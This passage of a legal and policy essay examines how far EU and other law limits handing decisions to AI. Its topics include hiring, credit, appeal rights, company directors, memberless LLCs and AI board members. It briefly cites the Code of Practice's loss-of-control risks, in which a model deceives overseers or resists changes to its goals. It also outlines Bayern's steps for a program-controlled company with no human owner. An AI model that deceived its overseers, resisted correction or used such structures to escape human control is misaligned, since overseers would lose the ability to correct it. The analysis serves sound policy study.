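| Media and companionship | Mostly no | AI Act, Article 50, requires disclosure; Annex III point 8(b) covers AI meant to influence votes | Most of what people read, watch and talk to |
| Military planning | No | AI Act, Article 2(3), excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | All of it |
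| AI research | No | AI Act, Article 2, excludes systems built solely for scientific research, and development work before a product's release | Daily research decisions; separate duties apply to the most capable models |

The clear duties are in hiring and credit, where a machine can wrong a particular person. Even there, the law limits how a company delegates more than how much. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on how to comply with the Act. They describe a recruitment process in which software extracts information from CVs, converts it into numbers, scores the candidates and draws up a shortlist, and recruiters make only the final choice. A company can delegate all the earlier stages and still comply, provided that people can oversee the system properly. Punzi and colleagues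 add that a firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's AI model may not get the technical information it needs, so the recruiters who use the tool may struggle to oversee it.

The Act treats an AI system that drafts a small claims judgment as high-risk, because it helps a judge apply the law to the facts, but not one that drafts the statute the judge applies. Legislators still vote on the text, but the Act would not require a ministry to oversee the AI it relied on to propose, draft and assess its bills. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make legislation more complex, which would make it harder for legislators to know what they are voting for.

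For media and companionship, the law requires disclosure. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* explains that under Article 50, in force since August 2026, chatbot providers must make clear that users are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Publishers must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This encourages them to keep an editor but does not require it. *Label Me This* (2026), by the American law firm Jones Walker, points out that a label shows how content was made but not whether it is true or who is responsible for it. Labels also do not prevent dependence, since people who spend every evening talking to an AI companion usually know it is AI.

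The Commission reviews the list every year and can add or remove uses without a new law. It can add a use only if the use falls within the eight areas and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as those already listed. Drafting laws might fit under democratic processes. Corporate strategy fits none of the areas, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add it.

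### How fast companies delegate

According to the National Law Review, most AI falls in the Act's minimal-risk category, which carries none of these duties. Available figures don't separate covered from uncovered uses, but they give some idea of the speed of adoption.

McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. These figures are self-reported and do not show whether the agents answer customers' emails or choose suppliers.

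Smaller firms have moved less. The US Census Bureau's survey found that 18 per cent of American firms used AI, rising to 22 per cent eight months later, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. The survey counts a bakery and a national bank equally, and it counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI only to write advertisements. Most American firms are also not subject to the EU's duties.

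The fastest change is at an AI developer. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, Anthropic used its own models to rate who led what, and one AI developer is a poor guide to other industries. But if the estimate is roughly right, AI went from leading almost none of an important function to leading a quarter of it in six months. By comparison, the AI Act's high-risk duties will have taken more than six and a half years to go from proposal to application.

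Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 people. Thirty recruit and manage staff, 120 assess and price health and life policies for individuals, and the rest work on car and home insurance, investments, claims, marketing and software. The high-risk duties cover at most the work of the first two groups. The insurer could keep those 150 people and hand the other 85 per cent of its jobs to AI while meeting those duties. Article 22 would apply to some of the automated work, such as fully automated refusals of large claims, but not to the investments or the software.

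Coverage could matter more than this example suggests if other decisions depend on the covered ones. Supporters of the mandates can argue this for policing and the courts, because people who control those can still enforce new limits on the rest of the economy. The argument is harder to make for hiring and credit. For example, whoever decides which products an insurer sells and which offices it closes also decides how many people it needs to hire.

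### What the model rules mean by loss of control

The Act does have rules on loss of control, in the part that regulates AI models. The law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break them, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

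A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. It names loss of control as one of four risks that providers of these models must always consider, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, change or shut down a model, for instance because the model deceives them, resists changes to its goals or improves itself.

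The insurer's AI would pass this test because it prices car policies as instructed, and managers can change its instructions or switch it off whenever they like. The insurer may have nobody left who could do the work without it, but the Code's definition concerns the model's behaviour, not the customer's dependence on it.

The Act could be read more broadly, because it defines systemic risk to include foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole", and a gradual loss of human influence would seem to be one. A provider that accepted this reading could study how its customers use the model and which functions they can no longer perform without it. But the definition ties the risk to a model's own advanced capabilities, and the duties fall on each provider separately. If five companies each supplied a fifth of the AI that runs an economy, each could reasonably conclude that its own model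 had not caused the dependence. It is also unclear what any of them should do about it, short of refusing customers whom the other four would accept.

The model rules come closest to covering delegation when the delegated work is AI research. The Code lists a model's ability to create or improve AI models by itself among the possible sources of loss of control, so a company whose model does this must take the risk into account. But the company would examine whether the model could escape human direction, not whether its researchers still understand the work they supervise. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that would test that understanding.

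The Code also requires each provider to assign four roles, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power to carry them out. They are responsible for the risks of their company's model, but nobody at the insurer is similarly responsible for how much of the insurer's work the model now does.

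## Whether individual rights to refuse or appeal add up to a check

Nobody at the insurer has to answer for how much of its work AI does, but its customers might be able to object. Some laws let a person refuse an automated decision or appeal it to a human. If enough people used these rights, companies would have to keep staff who can decide cases without the software.

*The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of such rights, distinguishes three forms: contesting an AI's decision before a human reviewer, opting out of AI decisions in advance, and barring machines from certain decisions. It lists the European Union, China, the United States and the African Union among the many bodies that have endorsed some version. The first two depend on individuals using them.

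### What a person can demand

California comes closest to a right to refuse in advance. Regulations from its privacy agency took effect in January 2026 and give businesses until January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. If software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a decision about someone's loan, home, job, education or healthcare, the business must normally let that person opt out. But it can instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. There are further exceptions for hiring and for allocating work. A lender that wants to automate every initial decision will presumably choose to offer the appeal.

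*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) considers what might happen when someone uses the GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest an automated decision. If a human remakes the decision, with or without the software's help, the new decision is no longer solely automated, so the GDPR's safeguards no longer cover it. If the law lets someone contest a decision without also requesting human intervention, the company might respond with a second automated decision.

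In 2025, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act reversed the previous default by permitting solely automated decisions, including most decisions on consumer credit, unless they use special categories of personal data such as health records. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), organisations must still tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A minister can define what counts as meaningful human involvement, and so change how many decisions the safeguards cover.

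Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. xAI had sued to block it, and the federal government had moved to join the case, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act*. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision on matters such as lending, insurance, housing or employment, so a company can't avoid the law by having an employee make the final decision. After an adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to describe the software's role, and the person can correct wrong data and request human review (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

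Under Colorado's new law, the human reviewer must have training and the authority to override the software, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the software's answer. But companies owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. Depending on how the state interprets that phrase, a lender that has dismissed its loan officers might argue that human review has become unreasonably expensive. Customers can't sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). The implementing rules were still a draft in late October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf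 of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a right only to an explanation, not to a new decision. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer of a listed high-risk system what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if a person made it. Since the right depends on the high-risk list, it will probably have little effect before December 2027. An explanation can help people use other rights that do entitle them to a new decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) treats some explanation as a precondition for contesting a decision.

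### Huq's case against the right

Some scholars doubt that people should have a right to a human decision at all. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examined four possible grounds for such a right, mainly in decisions by the state, and rejected them all.

People are not reliably more accurate than machines. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes because residents objected, and it found far fewer once people made the choices instead. Huq also does not think that a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons justifies a general right to a human decision. A third objection is that machines judge individuals by statistics about other people. Huq replies that predictions, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date, rest on generalisations whoever makes them. He finds the objection stronger when the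 state has to establish what someone did in order to blame them for it.

Huq's fourth ground is closest to a gradual loss of control. He accepts that machine learning may give states and large companies more power over everyone else, but thinks it takes "heroic assumptions" to believe that scattered individuals, each vulnerable to pressure, will use a personal right to correct the imbalance. American defendants have had strong procedural rights for half a century, and the state has found other ways to get what it wants. Privacy laws that rely on consent have also disappointed. Huq would prefer to give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by software that is trained on sound data and respects due process, privacy and equality. He would not let machines make moral judgments or decide cases with nothing measurable to predict.

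The best reply is that how an institution treats people matters, whatever the outcome. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, opens with Plato's comparison of two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, prescribes without explanation and hurries to the next patient. The other treats free citizens, listens to them, and prescribes nothing until they agree. Scholars who would assess an AI judge only by whether its opinions persuade experts leave out this listening and agreement. Tasioulas names explainability, answerability and reciprocity as the values at stake, though he concedes that they don't rule out a machine properly replacing a judge.

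Susienka goes further for some high-stakes cases in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She argues that a person facing life in prison, or refused life-saving treatment, deserves a decision by someone who understands what it means for them and takes responsibility for it, even if the AI's answer was correct. She adds that people who hand such decisions to AI lose some of their capacity to take responsibility for their society. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar loss.

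This reply is strong for judges and doctors but weak for a €300 loan. It also doesn't answer Huq's fourth point, because a right can be worth having and still do nothing to restrain the powerful. Huq grants that requiring a human can slow state action and preserve some official discretion that lawmakers don't control. But he objects that these benefits go to everyone, so they shouldn't depend on which individuals happen to press their claims.

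### Why too few people refuse

Suppose a lender has one million customers who each apply once a year. Its software decides within seconds, but anyone may ask for a loan officer instead, and the lender keeps its human team only if at least 50,000 people a year ask. Let *c* be what asking costs a customer in waiting, effort and fees, and *p* what that customer gains from having a person decide the case. The team's survival is worth *b* to every customer, including those who never use it, because the lender could fall back on the team if the software failed or treated people badly. A self-interested customer refuses the software if

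*p* + *πb* > *c*,

where *π* is the probability that exactly 49,999 others refuse, so that this one refusal saves the team.

That probability is tiny. Even if each of the others independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, which puts the expected total right at the threshold, *π* is only about 1 in 550. If the team's survival is worth €100 to each customer, the chance of saving it adds 18 cents to the value of refusing. If the others each have a 4 per cent chance of refusing, *π* is practically zero. At €20 each, 50,000 refusals would cost €1 million in total and protect something worth €100 million, but nearly everyone who refuses does so for *p* alone. A customer who cared as much about the other 999,999 as about themselves would refuse if the total looked close, much as people vote in close elections, but nobody outside the lender knows the running total.

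The outcome therefore depends on how many people want a loan officer for their own benefit and how much they would pay for one. Suppose 200,000 people would choose one if it were free, and that number halves with every €10 increase in cost. Suppose also that each day of waiting costs a customer €4, and that one customer in ten switches away from the option the lender has preselected.

| Cost of a human decision to the customer | Human decisions if software is preselected | Human decisions if a loan officer is preselected |
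|---|---|---|
| None | 180,000 | 280,000 |
| Two-day wait (€8) | 103,000 | 203,000 |
| Five-day wait (€20) | 45,000 | 145,000 |
| Five-day wait and a €10 fee (€30) | 22,500 | 122,500 |

When software is the preselected option, the team closes once the wait exceeds about four and a half days. The lender controls the wait and can shrink the team without breaking any rule. If it doesn't replace two loan officers who leave, the queue lengthens, fewer customers ask for a loan officer, and the lender can cite falling demand when it cuts the team again.

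Fees for human review put most people off, but a fee that covers the whole cost gives the lender a reason to keep a few loan officers for customers who can pay. Levesque (2024) calls this arrangement "analog privilege", in which a select few get human attention and everyone else gets an automated approximation. Wealthier customers would then have less reason to complain about the software.

The figures in the table are invented, and demand for human decisions may fall over time. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to calls for decisions by AI. These rights would also keep few people deciding applications. Deciding 50,000 applications at half an hour each takes about 16 full-time loan officers, compared with more than 300 for all million.

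### How often people appeal

No European regulator appears to publish a count of how often people invoke Article 22. Its forerunners, a French law of 1978 and an EU directive of 1995, had little effect. According to Huq, only one German court decision seems to have touched on the directive's version of the right.

The best figures on appeals come from American health insurance, although they mix decisions by software with decisions by staff. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that people with plans from the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56 per cent of the denials that people appealed. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that mostly cover older Americans, insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of these denials,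 and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those. Appeals therefore reversed about 306,000 denials at least in part, fewer than one in ten.

A 2023 lawsuit over software that UnitedHealth used to predict how long patients need care alleged a more extreme pattern, in which about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed and more than 90 per cent of the appealed denials were reversed. The company has said that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. In Britain, tribunals have in recent years found for the claimant in roughly two thirds of the appeals they heard about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. People made most of the original decisions.

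People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so a success rate of 80 per cent doesn't mean that 80 per cent of all denials were wrong. Still, if only one wrongly denied patient in ten appeals, the insurer keeps what it saved on the other nine. Appeals are also limited as a way of keeping people involved in decisions, because only those who are refused make them. Software that quickly approves most applications will lead to few appeals, and as it improves, a company will need fewer reviewers.

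Refusals can add up to a check when refusing is easy and many people learn of the option at once. In the summer of 2021, after press coverage of a plan to collect patient records from English family doctors, more than a million people opted out of sharing their health data in one month, the *Observer* reported. The government put the plan on hold. Opting out took a few minutes and delayed nobody's treatment, whereas the lender's customers have to wait for their money.

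### Ways to make refusals count

Preselecting the loan officer makes the largest difference in the example, since it adds 100,000 human decisions however long the wait. But the lender could put a button for an instant decision on the same page, or offer a lower interest rate to customers who press it. That discount has the same effect as a fee for choosing a person, so a default would need a rule against both discounts and fees.

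Acting together solves the problem that a single refusal changes nothing. Suppose a consumer association has 60,000 members among the lender's customers and could opt out for all of them after a vote. Each member would then compare a cost of €20 with a benefit of €100, because the vote would decide whether the team survived. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue for them, and a 2020 EU directive lets approved organisations bring actions on behalf of consumers, but neither lets a body opt out for its members. A union helped the Uber and Ola drivers bring their cases, which few of them could have afforded alone.

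*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for a group right to contest AI systems. This is compatible with the individual right that Kaminski and Urban (2021) defend in *The Right to Contest AI*. They intend that right to supplement rules for whole systems. A group could also ask questions that no single applicant has standing to ask, such as how many people at a lender can still decide a loan.

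Instead of relying on individual refusals, a legislator could directly require the capacity to decide applications without software. If the lender had to be able to decide 5 per cent of its applications this way, the work would take 25,000 hours a year and cost €1 million at €40 an hour, or €1 per customer. Sweden has a comparable rule for cash. Since 2021, the law has required the largest banks to keep providing cash services across the country, because most Swedes pay by card or phone and banks have little reason to handle cash.

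Loan officers who had no cases would lose their skill, so the lender would have to send them a random share of applications, and some customers would wait longer without having chosen to. A regulator could check compliance with the rule by counting staff and testing them, without relying on complaints. If the lender had to switch off its software, sixteen loan officers could not process a million applications, but they could train others to do the work.

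## Posts that the law keeps for natural persons

A law that made the lender keep sixteen loan officers would be new, but laws have long reserved particular posts for humans. A company must have human directors, and only a licensed person may practise medicine. Legislators wrote most of these rules without AI in mind. The rules apply whether or not anyone complains, and because they attach to the post, they apply even if an AI system isn't on the EU's high-risk list. They might therefore limit the use of AI in corporate strategy, which the AI Act's oversight duties don't cover.

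### Three rules for company directors

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires every director to be a natural person, and most of the largest American companies have their legal home in Delaware. California and Nevada have the same requirement, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*. But Section 141 allows a company to be managed "under the direction of" its board, so the board can leave daily decisions to executives or software. A company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, can also give the board's powers to another "person or persons", a phrase that lacks the word "natural". Software isn't a person in law, but a company is, so a court might one day have to decide whether a company run by software could hold those powers.

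The British rule is looser. A company needs at least one director who is a natural person, but its other directors may be companies, according to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*. The government can order a company without a natural person as director to appoint one. Before that Act, companies could fill the whole board (Oxford Law Blogs, 2017). In 2015 Parliament passed provisions that would normally limit directorships to natural persons, but Company Law Club's *Number of Directors* lists them as not yet in force.

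Germany's rule goes furthest on paper. Section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act, as reproduced by ZAAR, a labour-law centre in Munich, allows only natural persons with full legal capacity on the management board and requires the board to run the company "on its own responsibility". If the company's share capital exceeds €3 million, the board needs at least two members unless the articles allow one.

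None of these rules ties the number of directors to the company's number of employees or amount of work. As far as company law is concerned, an insurer could replace all 1,000 of its employees with software and still comply with any of the three rules by keeping one or two people on its board.

Some critics want to relax the rule for reasons unrelated to control over AI. The Oxford article argues that companies should be able to hire a specialist firm as their board. Daeenabi, in a *Hastings Law Journal* note, thinks the justification for requiring natural persons is largely historical, and would let companies appoint AI directors alongside human ones.

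### A director who always follows the software

If the insurer's two directors put every decision to an AI system and adopted whatever it recommended, they could breach their duties, because company law expects directors to use their own judgment.

Section 173 of the British Act says that a director "must exercise independent judgment". But directors don't breach that duty if they act in a way the company's constitution authorises, so a company could try to write obedience to the software into its articles, though its directors would still owe a duty of care. British law also recognises a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the board usually follows and who can take on a director's duties. A dominant shareholder can be a shadow director, but software can't, because it isn't a person. American law on agents has a similar gap, since both the agent and whoever the agent acts for must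 be persons, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. The insurer's directors would be following an adviser that owes the company no duties.

In Delaware, directors can rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with reasonable care. But in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, based mostly on a 20-minute presentation. A year later the legislature let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so.

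German lawyers distinguish between core leadership decisions, which the management board has to make itself, and ordinary management, which it can delegate. Others can prepare a core decision, but the line between preparing it and making it is unsettled. AI makes that line harder to draw, since a board that can't explain a forecast may not have taken responsibility for it. *KI in der Leitungsentscheidung des Vorstands der Aktiengesellschaft* (Langenbucher, 2023) takes up this problem.

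These duties are a weak check on AI because courts usually consider them only after a loss. If the software chooses better than the directors would, the company prospers and shareholders have no reason to sue. They are more likely to complain about a director who ignored good advice. So as the software improves, it becomes safer for a director to agree with it every time.

### Companies with no members

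Anyone who wanted to avoid human directors altogether could choose a different legal form. A limited liability company (LLC) is an American type of business whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like through a private operating agreement. It doesn't need a board. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that this flexibility lets software run a company that nobody owns. In outline:

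1. A person sets up an LLC as its only member.
2. The operating agreement provides that the company will do whatever a particular program determines.
3. The person withdraws, leaving the company with no members.
4. The company continues to exist, so it can own property and sign contracts, and the program controls what it does.

The law never has to recognise a program as a person, because an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to the states of an algorithm (Bayern, 2016, *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*).

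The third and fourth steps are the most doubtful. The model statute that many American states have followed dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, so the scheme works only in a state where the operating agreement can override that rule. According to Technical.ly, some states do allow an LLC with no members, for example after all the partners have died, though legislators probably weren't thinking of AI. Bayern (2019) replies that the company could instead have thousands of members who can act only unanimously, since they would have no more power than no members at all. One permissive state would probably be enough, because courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

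Another objection is that judges would find some way to stop such a company, perhaps because they fear robots taking over. Bayern (2019) rejects this objection in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* His reading of the statutes may be right, but no court appears to have tested it, and judges can find new ways to avoid a result they dislike.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts that software can control companies and is alarmed by it. He expects such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller to arrest is an advantage. He adds that companies can move easily between legal systems, that states competing for incorporations have little reason to be strict, and that governments often can't tell who controls a company. On this last point, US policy moved in the direction he feared in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted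 domestic companies from a new duty to report their owners.

Banks are a practical obstacle to memberless companies, because American rules require banks to identify an individual who controls a company when it opens an account. Bayern's first essay suggested cryptocurrency as a way around this. The larger obstacle is motive, since whoever set up a memberless company would give up its profits, while an ordinary owner can delegate just as much to software and keep the profits. Memberless companies could therefore matter for crime, but a gradual loss of control can happen without them.

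Arbel and co-authors (2026) propose a company that fits the more likely case. Humans would own an "A-corp" and AI systems would run it. The law could connect the AI systems' actions to the owners, and the company's assets would give the AI systems something to lose, so the threat of liability might influence them. The proposal deals with accountability by legalizing companies that no human manages.

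### AI systems in boardrooms and a cabinet

Several organisations have announced that an AI system holds a senior post. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures said it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. VITAL reportedly had an equal vote on investments, but under Hong Kong law it was only an observer. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC gave an AI system called Aiden Insight an observer's seat on its board and acknowledged that it had no vote.

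Kazakhstan went further in October 2025, when its state fund Samruk-Kazyna, which controls many of the country's largest oil, uranium and railway companies, gave an AI system called SKAI a voting seat on its board. By January SKAI had taken part in six meetings with three to seven items each, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), which means it had voted on 18 to 42 items. It voted in favour almost every time, as the human members did, so its vote probably never changed a result.

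That month an association of minority shareholders published a reply from the financial regulator, TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (2026) reports. The regulator wrote that only a natural person can be a director of a joint-stock company, even a state-owned one, and that an independent director needs professional judgment and personal responsibility. After a change to the board in March, Kazinform's *ەربولات دوسايەۆ «سامۇرىق-قازىنا» ديرەكتورلار كەڭەسىنەن شىعارىلدى* (2026) listed six members, all human.

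The old rule evidently had some force here, though outside shareholders had to raise it. The fund had said that SKAI would make its governance more transparent. Smolina (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* that investigators detained the fund's chief executive in November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. There is no sign that the case concerns anything SKAI voted on, but SKAI nearly always voted with the rest of the board, so it could hardly have been much of a check on the board.

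Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister in September 2025. Its announced task was to oversee public procurement and make it more transparent, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for 'AI minister'* (2026). It had launched that January as the virtual assistant on the state's online services portal. The government's page, quoted in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, describes it as a Minister of State and reports 36,000 documents with its digital seal.

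Diella has no ministerial powers in law. The president's decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", and Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Diella addressed parliament in Rama's speaking time. Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees about the virtual minister. In October 2026 the court rejected the request without ruling on its merits. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The court wrote that technology can't create, extend or transfer public powers, and that the official who holds a power always remains responsible for it. It also called for human oversight and a way to suspend such systems.

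Two judges dissented, holding that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that the title of minister was more than a matter of image (24 Ore, *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"*, 2026).

The majority found that the constitution's rules for ministers had never applied to Diella, which kept those rules intact. The ruling settles who is responsible for a contract but does little to determine who chooses the winner. An official with some oversight of the system could probably follow Diella's recommendation on every tender and still comply with the ruling. It is unclear how much procurement work Diella does.

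### Licensed professions

Some licensing laws go further than the rules for directors and ministers because they specify which acts a qualified person has to perform. The examples below include recent laws about AI, an older engineering rule and two cases in which regulators have let AI do more.

| Rule or decision | What a person must do | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law, August 2025 | Conduct the therapy; AI may not make "independent therapeutic decisions" or communicate therapeutically with clients | Scheduling, billing and notes; drafts of treatment plans that the therapist reviews and approves |
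| California health-insurance law, in force since January 2025 | Decide whether care is medically necessary; this "shall be made only by" a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional | Sort and summarise requests, but not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Model engineering law that US states adapt | Keep "direct control and personal supervision" of the engineering work | Calculations, models and drawings |
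| English regulator's approval of the law firm Garfield.Law, May 2025 | Named solicitors answer for the firm's work | Letters and court documents for small debt claims, with the client's approval at each step |
| Utah's prescription trial, from January 2026 | Write the original prescription; doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine | Renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines |

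The Illinois law preserves the most human work. Like the rule on airline pilots, it ties the number of people to the amount of work, so a practice that doubles its therapy sessions needs about twice as many therapists. The state can fine a violator up to $10,000. But the law does not stop people from taking their troubles to a general chatbot that is not advertised as therapy, and many do.

California's law requires a person to make the decision when a patient could lose treatment. It sets no minimum time per case, so by itself it might not stop licensed doctors from rejecting requests within seconds, as they allegedly did at Cigna. A licence does give doctors a reason to resist that pace, because they answer to a medical board as well as to their employer. An employer can dismiss a loan officer who objects, but a doctor can cite the board's standards when refusing and can take the licence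 to another employer.

Utah's trial, which the state runs with the company Doctronic, moves the decision to renew some prescriptions from doctors to software. The trial excludes controlled medicines for pain and attention disorders, and a person must have prescribed the medicine first. Once the software has passed the early reviews in a class of medicine, it can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's approval. The trial could spare patients a wait for a routine signature, and waits like this make it hard to defend reserving tasks for people. A bill introduced in the US Congress in January 2025 would go further and let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the federal medicines regulator had approved the technology. The same sponsor had introduced a similar bill in 2023.

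### Laws that deny AI legal status

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law has a similar list that includes land and bodies of water. The lists suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns for the rights of rivers as about AI.

Utah denied AI personhood and, less than two years later, let AI renew prescriptions. The two policies don't conflict, because software doesn't need rights or legal status to do a doctor's work. Diella, which the court treated as a tool, doesn't need them for its work either.

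Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, is broader. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from owning property, and stop them from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. The ban on AI managers might block Bayern's scheme in Ohio, since the operating agreement puts a program in charge, but the ban on AI owning property wouldn't, because the company is the owner in his scheme. Ohio's courts would also normally apply another state's law to the internal affairs of a company formed in that state. The bill would not prevent a human manager from adopting everything an AI system proposed.

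### Blame, refusal and decision

If AI has no legal status, courts have to look for a responsible person or company when something goes wrong. This discourages recklessness, but less than one might expect, because large companies usually insure their directors, and the blame may fall on a junior employee who had little control, a problem Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

A human director can also reject the software's advice, but the risk of being dismissed for it depends on the country. Shareholders in a British company can remove a director by a simple majority vote, and in most Delaware companies they can do so without giving a reason. In Germany only the supervisory board can dismiss a member of the management board, and it needs a serious cause, although a vote of no confidence by the shareholders normally counts as one. So a German director has somewhat more room to reject the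 advice when the owners would prefer to follow it.

Of the rules here, only those that name the task come close to ensuring that a person decides, and even they can be met with little more than a signature when the task is a quick approval. The Illinois rule avoids this because a therapist can't conduct an hour of therapy in 15 seconds. Company law has no equivalent rule for directors. The insurer's board could meet once and, on the software's advice, approve replacing all 1,000 employees. Each director who had properly considered the decision would have done what the post requires.

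## Proposals to reserve whole functions for human decision

The insurer's directors could approve replacing all 1,000 employees because company law requires directors to be people but leaves open how they reach their decisions. A stronger rule would reserve certain decisions for people, so that AI could not make them even if it would decide well and a competent person were supervising it. An oversight duty, by contrast, allows AI to decide or advise as long as a person supervises it. To reserve decisions, legislators would have to choose which functions stay with people, a choice that Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act leave to each organisation.

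### How "human in command" became human oversight

In May 2017, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), a body of employers', workers' and civil-society representatives that advises the EU institutions, called for a "human-in-command" approach in its opinion on AI. Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion, explained in EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* that, beyond having technical control, people should be "in command of if, when and how AI is used", including which tasks they transfer to it. She said society should decide whether it wants AI to do certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions.

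According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller also proposed that the degree of risk determine who decides. People would make high-risk decisions, possibly with a machine's help. A machine could make other decisions, provided that a person could explain the reasons for them.

According to EU Reporter, the Commission announced an expert group on AI in March 2018, and Muller welcomed it as a response to the EESC's requests. The group's 2019 ethics guidelines included human in command as one of three models of oversight, alongside human in the loop and human on the loop. By then the idea had narrowed. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary, gives the example of an AI system that decides on employees' pay rises. The people in command would not look at individual decisions, only check that the results stay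 within a defined level of parity. Muller wanted society to be in command, but in this example the employer is in command and has already let AI set pay.

The AI Act narrowed the idea again, mostly to an overseer's choice not to use a system in a particular case. The most likely reason is that the EU passed the Act mainly under its power to harmonise the internal market. A market law can set conditions that a product must meet before sale, and an assessor can check, for example, whether software has a stop button. But member states prefer to decide for themselves how to organise their administration, including whether a benefits agency should let software decide claims.

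The Act bans a few uses of AI. The ban that comes closest to reserving a function for humans covers software that predicts, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on facts.

*In Principle* points out that no article directly orders deployers to have a person oversee a high-risk system while they use it. Article 26 specifies who should oversee the system, but a literal reading might allow a deployer to have no overseer. The commentary rejects that reading because the preamble treats oversight as necessary and deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which have to describe the oversight measures.

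### The reservation of humanity

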